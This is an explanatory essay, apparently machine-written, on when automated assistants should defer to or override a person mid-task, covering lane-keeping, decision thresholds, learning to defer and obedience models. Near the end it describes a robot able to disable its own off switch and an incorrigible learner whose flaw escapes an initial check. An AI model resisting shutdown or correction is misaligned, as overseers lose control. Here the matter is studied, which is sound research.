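# When an AI assistant should defer to a person and when it should override them in real time

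## When a machine steps into a task a person is doing

Some automated systems monitor a person performing a task and can change what the person does as they do it. A lane-keeping system turns a car's steering wheel. A powered wheelchair steers round an obstacle that the user's joystick command would have driven it into, and a text editor rewrites a word its user has just typed. The *performer* is the person carrying out the task, and the *assistant* is the automated system. The assistant *defers* when it lets the performer's action stand, even if it would have acted differently. It *overrides* when it changes, blocks, replaces or reverses that action without asking first.

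A driver on a two-lane road comes up behind a cyclist who has stopped at the edge of the lane. The car starts to move over the centre line, and the driver has not signalled. A lane-keeping assistant measures the lane markings, the car's angle to them and the force on the steering wheel. Those readings fit both a driver who is drifting while looking at a phone and one who has seen the cyclist and is leaving room to pass. If the driver is inattentive and the assistant defers, the car carries on towards oncoming traffic (a missed error). If the driver is passing on purpose and the assistant steers back into the lane, it points the car at the cyclist (a wrong override). If a camera detects the cyclist, a deliberate pass becomes more likely but not certain, since a driver who never noticed the cyclist can also drift outwards.

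### The person under supervision

In the more familiar arrangement, called "human in the loop", a machine proposes or takes actions, and a person approves, corrects or stops them. In the lane-keeping case, the person acts and the machine checks. This also differs from automation in the usual sense, because the driver near the cyclist is still driving. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the term as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out.

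In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) surveyed 55 systems in which a person and an AI control the same thing through one interface, including games, cars, wheelchairs, drones and surgical robots. By their classification, the AI supervises the person in 23 systems, including all nine mobility aids, which are mostly powered wheelchairs. The person supervises the AI in 9, including Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, which drives the car from on-ramp to off-ramp while the driver watches and stands ready to take over. In 6 systems each supervises the other, and in 17 neither does. Cimolino and Graham were looking for the range of designs, so their counts don't show how many people use each kind.

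A person who approves a machine's action can compare it with what they want, but an assistant that supervises a person has to infer the person's goal, usually from the same action that may be wrong.

### Forms of intervention

An assistant that disagrees with the driver has more options than taking the wheel or doing nothing. The table lists them, roughly from weakest to strongest, as they would apply near the cyclist.

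| Form | What the assistant does | What stays in the driver's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Shows whether the oncoming lane is clear before the car moves out | The decision and the whole action |
| Warn | Sounds a tone or vibrates the wheel as the car reaches the line | The decision and the whole action, with less time to think |
| Resist | Pushes the wheel back with a force the driver can overpower | The action, at the price of extra effort |
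| Blend | Steers by a weighted mixture of the driver's command and its own | A share of the action |
| Block | Stops the car from crossing the line | Every action except the forbidden one |
| Replace | Steers a path of its own and disregards the wheel | Nothing, until control returns or the driver cancels the assistant |
| Reverse afterwards | Lets the car cross, then brings it back | The action, but not its result |

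An assistant that only advises or warns is still deferring, however loud the warning. Blending, blocking, replacing and reversing are overrides. Resistance can be either, depending on how the person responds. When an assistant pushes on the steering wheel, a driver with a firm grip can keep the car on course, but the same push will change the car's course if the driver's grip is light.

Real products usually fit more than one row of the table. Cimolino and Graham describe Volvo's Lane Keeping Aid, which vibrates the wheel to inform the driver and turns it to amend the steering when the car unexpectedly crosses the lane markings. Acrobot, a surgical robot for knee replacement, resists the surgeon's hand at the edge of a region marked out in advance, in order to block any cut beyond it. One of the wheelchairs in the survey takes the plain average of the user's command and the path planner's.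 Another compares the two and sends its own command to the motors when it classifies the user's as an error. In a game called Gekku Aim, the player chooses when to shoot, and at the last moment the software replaces the player's aim with a shot at the nearest opponent. In 42 of the 55 systems surveyed, the person's and the machine's commands combine, and in the other 13 only one of them goes through at a time.

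The ranking from weak to strong is only rough. Blending that gives the machine a tenth of the steering leaves the driver more control than resistance that takes both arms to overcome. Reversal is mild when the person's action can be undone, as when a deleted paragraph is restored, and dangerous when it can't. If a car swings back into its lane halfway through passing a cyclist, it could hit the cyclist, who is now beside it.

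In practice, the choice between these forms depends largely on who the designers think knows better. Cimolino and Graham find that designers of smart wheelchairs expect the user to err, so they build machines that interpret commands instead of obeying them. Designers of surgical robots expect a surgeon who is less precise than the machine but far more knowledgeable and prudent, so their robots filter out hand tremor or push back at a boundary but never operate on the surgeon's behalf. Neither assumption fits drivers well, because the same person may be the best-informed party on the road at one moment and half asleep twenty minutes later. A fixed assumption about the driver's competence is therefore of limited use in a lane-keeping assistant.

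### From "Do What I Mean" to mixed initiative

Programmers met the problem early, and in a forgiving form. Around 1965 Warren Teitelman, then a doctoral student at MIT, began a system called PILOT that stood between a programmer and a running program. When PILOT detected an error, according to Teitelman, in *Toward a Programming Laboratory* (1969), it took corrective action that followed the user's earlier instructions. The user had therefore authorised each kind of correction beforehand. His next system dropped that condition. Teitelman, in *History of Interlisp*, recalls a night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled characters. Any competent programmer looking over his shoulder, he reasoned, would have understood what he was typing without knowing what the program was for, so a computer could do the same. The result was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which he dates to 1970. (Xerox's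 *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* (1983) puts its introduction in 1968.)

DWIM ran when the Lisp interpreter, the program that runs Lisp code, could not resolve a name. It measured how closely the unknown name matched each name in a list of known ones. If the only difference was a doubled letter or two swapped letters, DWIM corrected the name, printed a message and let the computation continue. For a looser match, it suggested the closest name and asked the user whether to use it. If nobody answered, it chose yes or no based on how close the match was. Teitelman writes that users would come back from a coffee break to find a finished computation and several corrections.

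The *DWIM* chapter of the later Interlisp-D Reference Manual describes two settings for the facility. In CAUTIOUS mode, the program announced most corrections and waited for approval, but it went ahead with most of these if no answer came within a set time. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections immediately but still asked about some. In the manual's example of a short function with five typing errors, TRUSTING mode repaired three without asking. It asked for approval on the other two, where a digit had been typed instead of a parenthesis, because those repairs rearranged the structure of the program. It also waited three times as long for an answer about them as it did for a misspelling.

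The manual says that DWIM almost never made a wrong correction but gives no counts, and Teitelman concedes that some users reviled the feature. The manual's better argument is that a wrong correction did little harm. DWIM acted only after the interpreter had failed, so the programmer would have had to step in anyway. The programmer could also interrupt a bad correction and reverse it with UNDO, a command Teitelman introduced in the same system. The manual allows one exception, a correction that sets off a destructive computation before anyone can stop it, but adds that this had not yet happened. The driver near the cyclist has neither protection, because the steering command is valid and nothing has failed when the assistant must act, and a collision cannot be undone.

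Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and became known for its scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. Above that it informs the person less and less, until at level 10 it decides and acts alone, disregarding the person. DWIM's CAUTIOUS mode, with its timed default, is close to level 6, and its TRUSTING mode is close to level 7.

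A single number describes a lane-keeping assistant poorly, however, because its level changes during the journey. It sits at level 1 for nearly the whole journey, but jumps to level 7 or higher for half a second near the cyclist. The number also hides which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One assistant might detect the cyclist and estimate the width of the gap without the driver's help, but leave the choice and the steering to the driver. Another with much cruder sensing might take over the steering. An overall score could rank the two together, even though the second would be more alarming to drive.

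Neither scheme specifies when the machine should move from one level to another. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) addresses that decision for office software in which either the user or the program can make the next move. Its twelve principles include considering uncertainty about the user's goal, giving the user an easy way to end the service, and limiting the harm from poor guesses. Horvitz illustrated them with LookOut, an addition to Microsoft's Outlook that read the open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, using a statistical text classifier trained at first on about 1,000 messages. LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking, depending on that probability and on how much each outcome would help or hurt the user. When it could not determine a date, it opened the calendar at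 the likely week instead of guessing a day. If it asked while the user was busy, it waited for a while and then disappeared.

Horvitz also timed how long people read a message before they turned to the calendar. They took longer with longer messages, so LookOut waited longer before offering help. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to an email user, who can dismiss a mistaken offer with one click. Near the cyclist, there is no time for that delay. This almost rules out asking the person, the middle option LookOut used whenever it was unsure, and leaves the assistant to warn, resist or override.

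Language models, AI systems trained to predict text that can follow instructions and reason in words, can use information about a person's purpose, which DWIM lacked. They can infer what an odd-looking action is for from what the person doing the task has written, asked for or said earlier. Vision-language models, which also take images as input, can do the same with a scene showing a stopped cyclist and a gap in the traffic. Many of these models can also act, so one system can both infer the purpose and make the correction.

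### Four things an override can change

The obvious measure of an override is the result of the task, such as whether the car gets past the cyclist without harm. An override also changes the driver's actual control, meaning how far the driver's own movements determine where the car goes. The sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects, is separate from actual control. An override may also change unassisted performance, meaning how well the driver drives once the assistant is gone.

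People can feel more in control than they are. Micron, a hand-held surgical instrument in Cimolino and Graham's survey, removes rapid tremor from the surgeon's movement before it reaches the tip of the tool. The surgeon may feel in complete control even though the tip moves differently from the hand. Whether the surgeon has lost control depends on what counts as control. The hand determines less of the tool's motion, but the surgeon's intention probably determines more of it, since nobody intends a tremor. A driver loses control in both senses when the car averages away a deliberate swerve.

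Designers sometimes give up some performance so that people still feel they did the task themselves. One experimental device in the survey uses electrical muscle stimulation, small currents through the skin that contract a muscle, to close a person's hand on a falling ruler. The device can react faster than any human, but if it fires before the wearer notices the ruler move, the catch may not feel like the wearer's own. It therefore waits a little, so that the wearer still reacts faster than they could unaided but feels that they made the catch.

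Effects on skill are the hardest to see because the assistant's help hides them. PossessedHand, another muscle-stimulation system, uses fourteen electrodes on the forearm to move a beginner's hand through a piece on the koto, a Japanese string instrument, so the right notes sound from the first session. When Cimolino and Graham wrote, it was still unknown whether systems of this kind improve creative performance in the long term. The lane-keeping assistant raises the same uncertainty. A driver whose car corrects every drift may learn to hold the lane better or may stop trying to, and the car's path can look the same in both cases as long as the assistant stays on.

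## The cost of a wrong override against the cost of a missed error

An assistant that steers the car back into its lane at the slightest sign of inattention will catch nearly every inattentive driver, but it will also resist many drivers who are moving over on purpose to pass a cyclist. If it waits until it is almost certain the driver is inattentive, it will leave the deliberate drivers alone but let more of the inattentive ones drift. How certain it should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

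### A threshold for stepping in

Let p be the probability that the performer is making an error. Let E be the loss from a missed error and W the loss from a wrong override. Every override, right or wrong, also carries a fixed cost c, such as the jolt of a moving wheel or some loss of the performer's own skill. The four possible outcomes then have these costs:

| | The performer is making an error | The performer's action is right |
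|---|---|---|
| The assistant defers | E | 0 |
| The assistant overrides | c | W + c |

Deferring has an expected cost of pE. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)W + c, because the assistant pays c every time and W only when the performer was right. It should therefore override when

pE > (1 − p)W + c,

which rearranges to

p > (W + c) / (E + W).

For example, if E = 100, W = 20 and c = 10, the threshold is 30/120, or 0.25. The assistant should then step in whenever the chance of an error is above one in four, even if the performer is probably right. If E is only 10, the threshold becomes 30/30, or 1, and the assistant never overrides. The same is true whenever c is at least as large as E, because the correction then does at least as much harm as the mistake.

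With these numbers, a wrong override is less harmful than a missed error, but near the cyclist it may be just as bad. If W is raised to 100, the threshold becomes 110/200, or 0.55, so the assistant needs to judge the driver more likely wrong than right before overriding.

The derivation also assumes that an override repairs the error completely. A late override does not, so E should include only the loss the assistant can still prevent. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) describes a driving video in which the gap to the car ahead closes rapidly. GPT-5.6-Luna, the model watching the video, gave its only warning 21 seconds late. Braking could hardly have helped by then, however high p was.

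Horvitz reached the same threshold using benefits instead of losses. He gave a utility between 0 and 1 to each of four outcomes: LookOut acts or does nothing, and the user does or does not have the goal it has guessed. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against the probability of the goal. They cross at a probability he calls p*, above which LookOut should act. If the goal is "to have this error corrected", doing nothing is better by W + c when the user lacks the goal, and acting is better by E − c when the user has it, so p* is (W + c)/(E + W).

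Horvitz also shows how the threshold shifts with the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to a user who is concentrating on something else, which raises p*. It does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, which lowers p*. Horvitz's rule uses the probability that the user wants the service, whereas p is the probability of an error. These can differ because people may not want their errors corrected.

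### Rare errors and false alarms

The value of p depends on how often people make errors as well as on how good the detector is. Suppose 1% of a driver's movements across the line are errors, and a detector flags 95% of the errors and 5% of the correct movements. Out of 10,000 movements, 100 are errors, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct movements. Only 95 of the 590 flagged movements are errors, so p after a flag is about 0.16. With a threshold of 0.25, the assistant should defer even when the detector flags a movement.

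If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, the detector flags only 99 correct movements, p rises to about 0.49, and the assistant should override. Overriding is the better choice whenever the false-alarm rate is below about 2.9%. Catching more errors would help far less. A detector that caught every error but kept the 5% false-alarm rate would raise p only to 0.17.

When drivers make fewer errors, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false. If only one movement in 1,000 is an error, the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate gives a p of about 0.09, and the assistant should go back to deferring. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applies this reasoning to cars: collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will be true, even with a sensitive detector that has a low false-alarm rate. But waiting for better evidence leaves the driver less time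 to respond. Jones describes this trade-off in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, where an earlier collision warning gives the driver more time but is more likely to be unnecessary.

False alarms also do damage that builds up over time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes a "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore the machine's advice. It cites 1985 work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person and a machine together could do better than the person alone only when false alarms were relatively rare. A driver can't ignore a steering wheel that turns by itself, but can grip it harder or switch the assistant off. W should include some allowance for these reactions.

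Some current systems have higher false-alarm rates than those in the worked example. *Speak When You See It* (2026) tested a detector that watches videos of people following instructions. The detector raised false alarms on 64 steps, more than a quarter of those without a mistake, and timely alarms on 59 steps with one. In a manual check of 25 detections, 13 named the wrong mistake. A person who hears a mislabelled alarm can still look for the real mistake, but an assistant that overrides them would change something that was fine and leave the mistake in place. A high p is therefore not enough to justify an override if the assistant would make the wrong correction.

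Some researchers avoid assigning an explicit value to W by limiting the rate of false alarms instead. *PROVIA* (2026) compares mistake detectors by the share of mistakes they catch at limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute of correct work. Such a limit is easier to explain to a user than a utility, but choosing one false alarm every ten minutes still implicitly sets W relative to E.

### Asking first

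An assistant that is unsure can also ask. Let q be the cost of the interruption and delay from asking, and suppose the performer answers correctly and fixes any error. With the first set of illustrative numbers and q = 15, deferring has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.15, and overriding does when p is above 0.75. In between, the assistant should ask. Horvitz also gets two thresholds when he adds a third line, for dialogue, to his graph. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user wants the service, asking first is usually worse than providing it.

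At the original threshold of 0.25, deferring and overriding both have an expected loss of 25, so if q is 25 or more, asking never improves on the better of the two. Lack of time can rule out asking even when q is small. Suppose the driver needs two seconds to understand and answer a question, but the car will cross the line in one. Asking then has an expected loss of q + pE, because the interruption adds q and the answer comes too late to prevent an error. Staying silent has an expected loss of only pE, so the choice is again between deferring and overriding.

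*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) describes an experiment with a deadline. Fifty people each played an office game with a software agent, sorting books and filing documents. Four versions of the agent had a fixed level of initiative, from waiting for commands to acting at once. A fifth, adaptive version asked what to do when it was unsure which label the person needed, and brought the label when it was confident. The adaptive agent's teams had the highest mean score, 220 against 197 to 211 for the others, but with ten people per version the differences were not statistically significant.

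The results were clearer for deliveries. A doorbell rang for a limited time, often outside the person's field of view, and the team lost the delivery if nobody answered. Teams with the adaptive agent or the agent with the most initiative, both of which could answer the door without permission, accepted significantly more deliveries than the rest. The experiment therefore supports acting without asking when time is short. It did not test overriding anyone, because the agent only changed its own actions and obeyed the person's commands.

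*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for a missing answer itself or ask a busy person. Asking has one cost when the agent submits the question, another when the person answers, and a further cost for each period the task waits. In one set of examples, the agent asks at once if the submission cost is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) adds that the cost of an interruption varies between programmers and between phases of their work, so a single value of q will often be wrong. An assistant can also spend the time reasoning instead of waiting for an answer. *PRISM* (2026) proposes an assistant that reasons slowly only when a case is close to its threshold, where a better estimate could change the decision.

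A question is useful only if the performer has the missing information. The driver near the cyclist can say whether the move was deliberate, but may know no more than the assistant about what is coming round the bend. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has language models report two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how much the user's request leaves unspecified. The agent asks only when the second number is high. Matsnev tested this on a benchmark of household tasks, half of which deliberately lacked details. Averaged over five models, it scored 73% higher than a single confidence number on a standard measure of asking at the right times, which penalises both missed and needless questions.

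### Reversibility

Whether someone can undo the damage affects both losses. If the performer can reverse the original action, the only loss from a missed error is the effort of reversing it, so E falls, the threshold rises, and the assistant should defer more often. If the performer can reverse the override, W falls and the assistant can step in sooner. In the first illustrative case, an undo button that cut W from 20 to 2 would lower the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.12. DWIM's UNDO command kept W low.

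Reversibility is usually a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent for which returning an item costs 10 and every other action, including cancelling an order before it ships, costs 1. A mistaken order therefore costs much more to undo once it ships, so an assistant that doubts an order should act before then. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for in some way, and those that allow neither.

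An undo can also look complete when it isn't. Readers may remember a public message after its author deletes it, and restoring a file from a saved copy can erase a colleague's later work. Both examples come from *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts AI agents' actions into five classes by how recoverable they are. By default, its software asks for approval before taking actions in the three least recoverable classes.

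Economists give a further reason for caution about irreversible acts. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises work by Arrow and Fisher and by Dixit and Pindyck, which holds that an irreversible commitment should clear a higher threshold than its expected outcome alone would suggest, because it removes the chance to decide later with better information. This favours deferring for as long as the assistant can still override a moment later. Near the cyclist, that time soon runs out. Letting the car cross the line is then as irreversible as steering it back, so the argument no longer favours either choice.

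### Learning to defer

The rule so far needs a value for p. A branch of machine learning estimates from data how reliable the person and the machine each are. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a simple version, which chooses whether a human or a machine should detect failures. It uses how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and how bad each outcome is. It makes one choice for the whole task, while "learning to defer" chooses separately for each case.

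Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the method as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a model passes a case on when it is not confident enough. They objected that rejection learning ignores how able the recipient is to judge the case. If a model is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should decide. Madras and colleagues therefore trained the model on the losses of the whole system, counting the model's own losses when it decides and the person's when it passes.

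Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a classifier together with a "rejector", the rule that passes cases to the human expert. They proved that, if all mistakes are equally bad, the best rejector passes a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. Their training method treats "defer" as an extra label and rewards choosing it on examples the expert got right. The designer can add a penalty for consulting the expert. Training the two parts together lets a classifier of limited capacity concentrate on the cases where the expert is weak.

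Learning to defer and the override rule both compare how likely two parties are to be right, but at different times. In learning to defer, the rejector decides before the expert has looked at the case, whereas a lane-keeping assistant acts after the driver has moved, and that movement is evidence about p.

The basic method assumes that the expert's errors depend only on the case. Madras and colleagues describe the human decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and Mozannar and Sontag draw the expert's answers from a distribution that doesn't change. Under this assumption, the expert is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start, whatever cases the model has passed to them in between.

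Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop the first half of that assumption. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their rejector accounts for how accuracy changes over a session and whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it on an image-labelling task with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. It beat a version that ignored time by about 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern over time. Feedback on recent answers added at most 0.36 points when the expert followed that pattern, and more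 when the expert departed from it.

Sending a case to an expert can make the expert less accurate on later ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models this by adding each case the expert receives to a running workload. The expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines, so the rejector, which decides which cases go to the expert, has to consider that sending one now may reduce accuracy on a harder one later. The method outperformed earlier ones, but the experts in those tests were simulated, followed the assumed fatigue curve and never recovered within a session.

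Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 online participants to classify images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. A deferral model had passed on all of the images. Participants correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies when these made up half of the images, but only 62% when they made up 90%. Accuracy fell on the common type rather than the rare one, and the researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that long runs of the same answer made people doubt themselves and switch. Deferral models can produce such lopsided sets. On chest X-rays, models set to pass on about 10% of all cases passed on 38% to 48% of those in the rare class. The galaxy participants were not experts and received no feedback, so radiologists may react differently. The result still contradicts the assumption that people's accuracy does not depend on which cases they receive.

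### Setting the costs and trusting the probabilities

The formula doesn't specify who chooses W and c. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves. A carmaker that sets the values alone has reason to give full weight to a crash after a missed drift and very little to irritation, since the driver is the one irritated.

Learning the costs from data solves only part of the problem. Banik and Hovakimyan's *Shared Autonomy* presents a system that learns the expected cost under human control and under AI control. It takes authority away from the AI when the AI's expected cost exceeds the human's by more than a switching penalty, which plays a similar role to c. Somebody still has to define those costs. The data are also one-sided, because once an assistant overrides, nobody sees what the performer's action would have led to. Mou and colleagues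 face the same problem, since a system that rarely defers cannot detect that a tired expert has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally to gather evidence, which is reasonable for labelling images but hard to justify when a car is drifting towards traffic.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats interruption, questioning and rollback as penalties to be weighed, much as the override rule does, but argues that a lack of authorisation cannot be another penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. On that view, the threshold applies only to kinds of override that the performer has already allowed.

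The rule also requires an accurate value of p. Under the standard definition of calibration, given in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a fraction p of the predictions a model makes with confidence p should be correct. The usual measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. But an assistant with a threshold of 0.25 mainly needs accurate confidence near 0.25, where the gap can be large even when the average is small.

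Language models tend to be overconfident about their own work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before they started. All of them overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points among the models with published figures. Estimating whether a person is making an error is a different task, but an assistant that overrates its own answer will tend to treat disagreement as the performer's mistake and so overestimate p. If the true p is 0.20 and the assistant puts it at 0.40, then with the first set of illustrative numbers it overrides at an expected cost of 26 when deferring would have cost 20. A designer could compensate by raising the threshold if the bias were constant, but in *Blind Spots* it varied widely between models and grew by two to three points on the harder of the two sets of tasks.

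## Reading a person's action as evidence of what they want

The probability p that the driver near the cyclist is making an error depends on what the driver has just done. Suppose that before the car moves, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.3 to a deliberate pass and 0.7 to inattentive drifting, and considers no other explanation. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) A driver who means to pass usually signals and steers out, sometimes steers out without signalling, and otherwise waits behind the cyclist. An inattentive driver mostly stays in the lane but sometimes wanders out of it, occasionally with the indicator still on from the last junction. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of the observed action under that explanation, then rescales the two products to add up to 1.

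| | Deliberate pass | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood of steering out with the indicator on | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.035 |
| **Probability after a signalled move** | **0.84** | **0.16** |
| Likelihood of steering out without the indicator | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| **Probability after an unsignalled move** | **0.125** | **0.875** |

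After a signalled move, p is 0.16, which is below the threshold of 0.25 from the earlier example, so the assistant defers. After an unsignalled move, p is 0.875, so it overrides. The indicator matters so much because a driver who means to pass is twelve times as likely to steer out with it on as a driver who is drifting.

Both answers depend on the numbers the designer chose. If the starting probability of a deliberate pass were below 0.2, the assistant would steer against a driver who had signalled. The likelihoods also describe an average driver. Suppose that this driver, when passing, steers out without the indicator 60% of the time and with it 10% of the time. After an unsignalled move, p should then be 0.54, but the assistant would calculate 0.875. The assistant also has no explanation on its list for a driver steering round a pothole, so no evidence can lead it to infer that this is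 happening.

### Obedience and its price

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a more general problem, in which a machine starts without knowing what a person values and learns it from a series of orders. In the paper's model, a human orders a robot (its word for any autonomous system) to take an action, and the robot either obeys or takes a different action. If the driver's steering counts as the order and the car's path as the action, the car overrides the driver when it disobeys.

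Human and robot share one goal, a high reward for the human, but only the human knows what produces it. Each action a in a situation s has measurable features φ(s, a), such as the time it saves or the distance it leaves to a cyclist. The human's preferences are a set of weights θ, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(s, a). The human does not always order the best action. The probability of ordering action a is proportional to

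exp(θ·φ(s, a) / β),

where β is the rationality parameter. As β approaches 0 the human always gives the best order, and as it grows the orders become random. With β at 2 and two actions to choose from, the human orders the better one 62% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 99% of the time if it is worth 10 more.

Serious mistakes are therefore rare in this model. That is reasonable for someone misjudging a close call, but not for someone who isn't paying attention. A driver looking at a phone is about as likely to drift towards a lorry as towards an empty lane.

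Milli and colleagues define two quantities. Obedience, O, is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward that the human can expect from the robot's choice compared with the order:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

A robot that always obeys has O = 1 and Δ = 0, since its action is always the one ordered. A positive Δ therefore requires O < 1, so the robot can improve on the human's decisions only by sometimes disobeying orders. Δ measures only reward, so it leaves out any moral limit on overruling people.

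The best possible robot in this model works out which weights are plausible given all the orders so far, averages them, and chooses the action that scores highest on that average. Its Δ is never negative, because obeying is always one of its options. Milli and colleagues proved that this robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. When the human never errs, the only weights that remain plausible are those that make the latest order the best available, so that order also scores highest on their average. If the human does err, the robot eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise the errors. In the long run it obeys only optimal orders, and Δ rises to the full amount that an obedient robot would have lost to the human's mistakes.

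A less rational human eventually gains more because the robot has more mistakes to correct. But erratic orders are poor evidence of what the human wants, so the robot learns more slowly and the advantage, Δ, can be smaller at first. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, Δ rose higher for less rational humans but took longer to reach that level. Similarly, an assistant in a hire car would have only a few hours with each driver, and it would have the most trouble inferring what the drivers who most needed correcting wanted.

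### Orders that the model cannot explain

Some orders don't make sense under any weights the human might give to an action's features. Milli and colleagues give an example of three actions with two features each, whose values are [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. With weights θ₁ and θ₂, the actions' rewards are −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best when the sum of the weights is positive, the first is best when it is negative, and all three tie when it is zero. No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so a robot that acts on its estimate of the weights will never follow an order to take it.

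The actions might be slowing down, holding the present speed and speeding up, with time saved and fuel burned as the features. This robot never holds the present speed, because in its model a driver should speed up if they value time more than fuel and slow down if they value fuel more. It would therefore treat an order to hold the present speed as a mistake. But the driver may want to keep pace with the traffic. The robot could make sense of the order if it had a third feature that measured the difference between the car's speed and the traffic's.

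Milli and colleagues tested robots whose list of features was wrong. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and Δ could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, and they still reached the full advantage in the end. Extra features give a robot more ways to make sense of an order, so designers who are unsure what people care about should include too many features rather than too few.

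Averaging over all plausible weights is best in theory, but a cruder method, maximum likelihood, gives the robot two protections that averaging does not. With this method, the robot picks the single set of weights under which the orders so far were most likely. It obeys the first order it receives as long as some set of weights would make that order the best one. It is also unaffected by a wrong value of β, which scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

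Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to check the model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, and for each one it works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. With a good list of features, it should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If it finds too often that it would have disobeyed, features are probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

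The check can miss other faults. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes one in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine learns a person's goals while working with them. The robot in the example records a good action and a bad one as the same action. During the initial period the human always orders the good action, and the robot's predictions look perfect. Afterwards the robot carries out the bad action every time. A lane-keeping assistant could fail this way if its software recorded both easing out by half a metre and swinging across the whole opposite lane as "crosses the line".

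### The off-switch game

A driver who feels the wheel turn and holds it firmly is giving the assistant another order, which is to stop. The assistant has already concluded that the driver is probably wrong, so it is not obvious why it should obey. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed this question for a robot that a human can switch off but that can also disable its own switch.

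The robot has three choices. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is a high U, but it doesn't know U's value. A perfectly rational human allows the action only when U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Deciding alone is worth max(E[U], 0), which is never more. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. A refusal is useful to the robot because it means the action would have done harm.

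Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A software assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, and the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice says yes with probability 0.6 and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. When the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice will say yes. Asking is still better, but only slightly, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking without asking.

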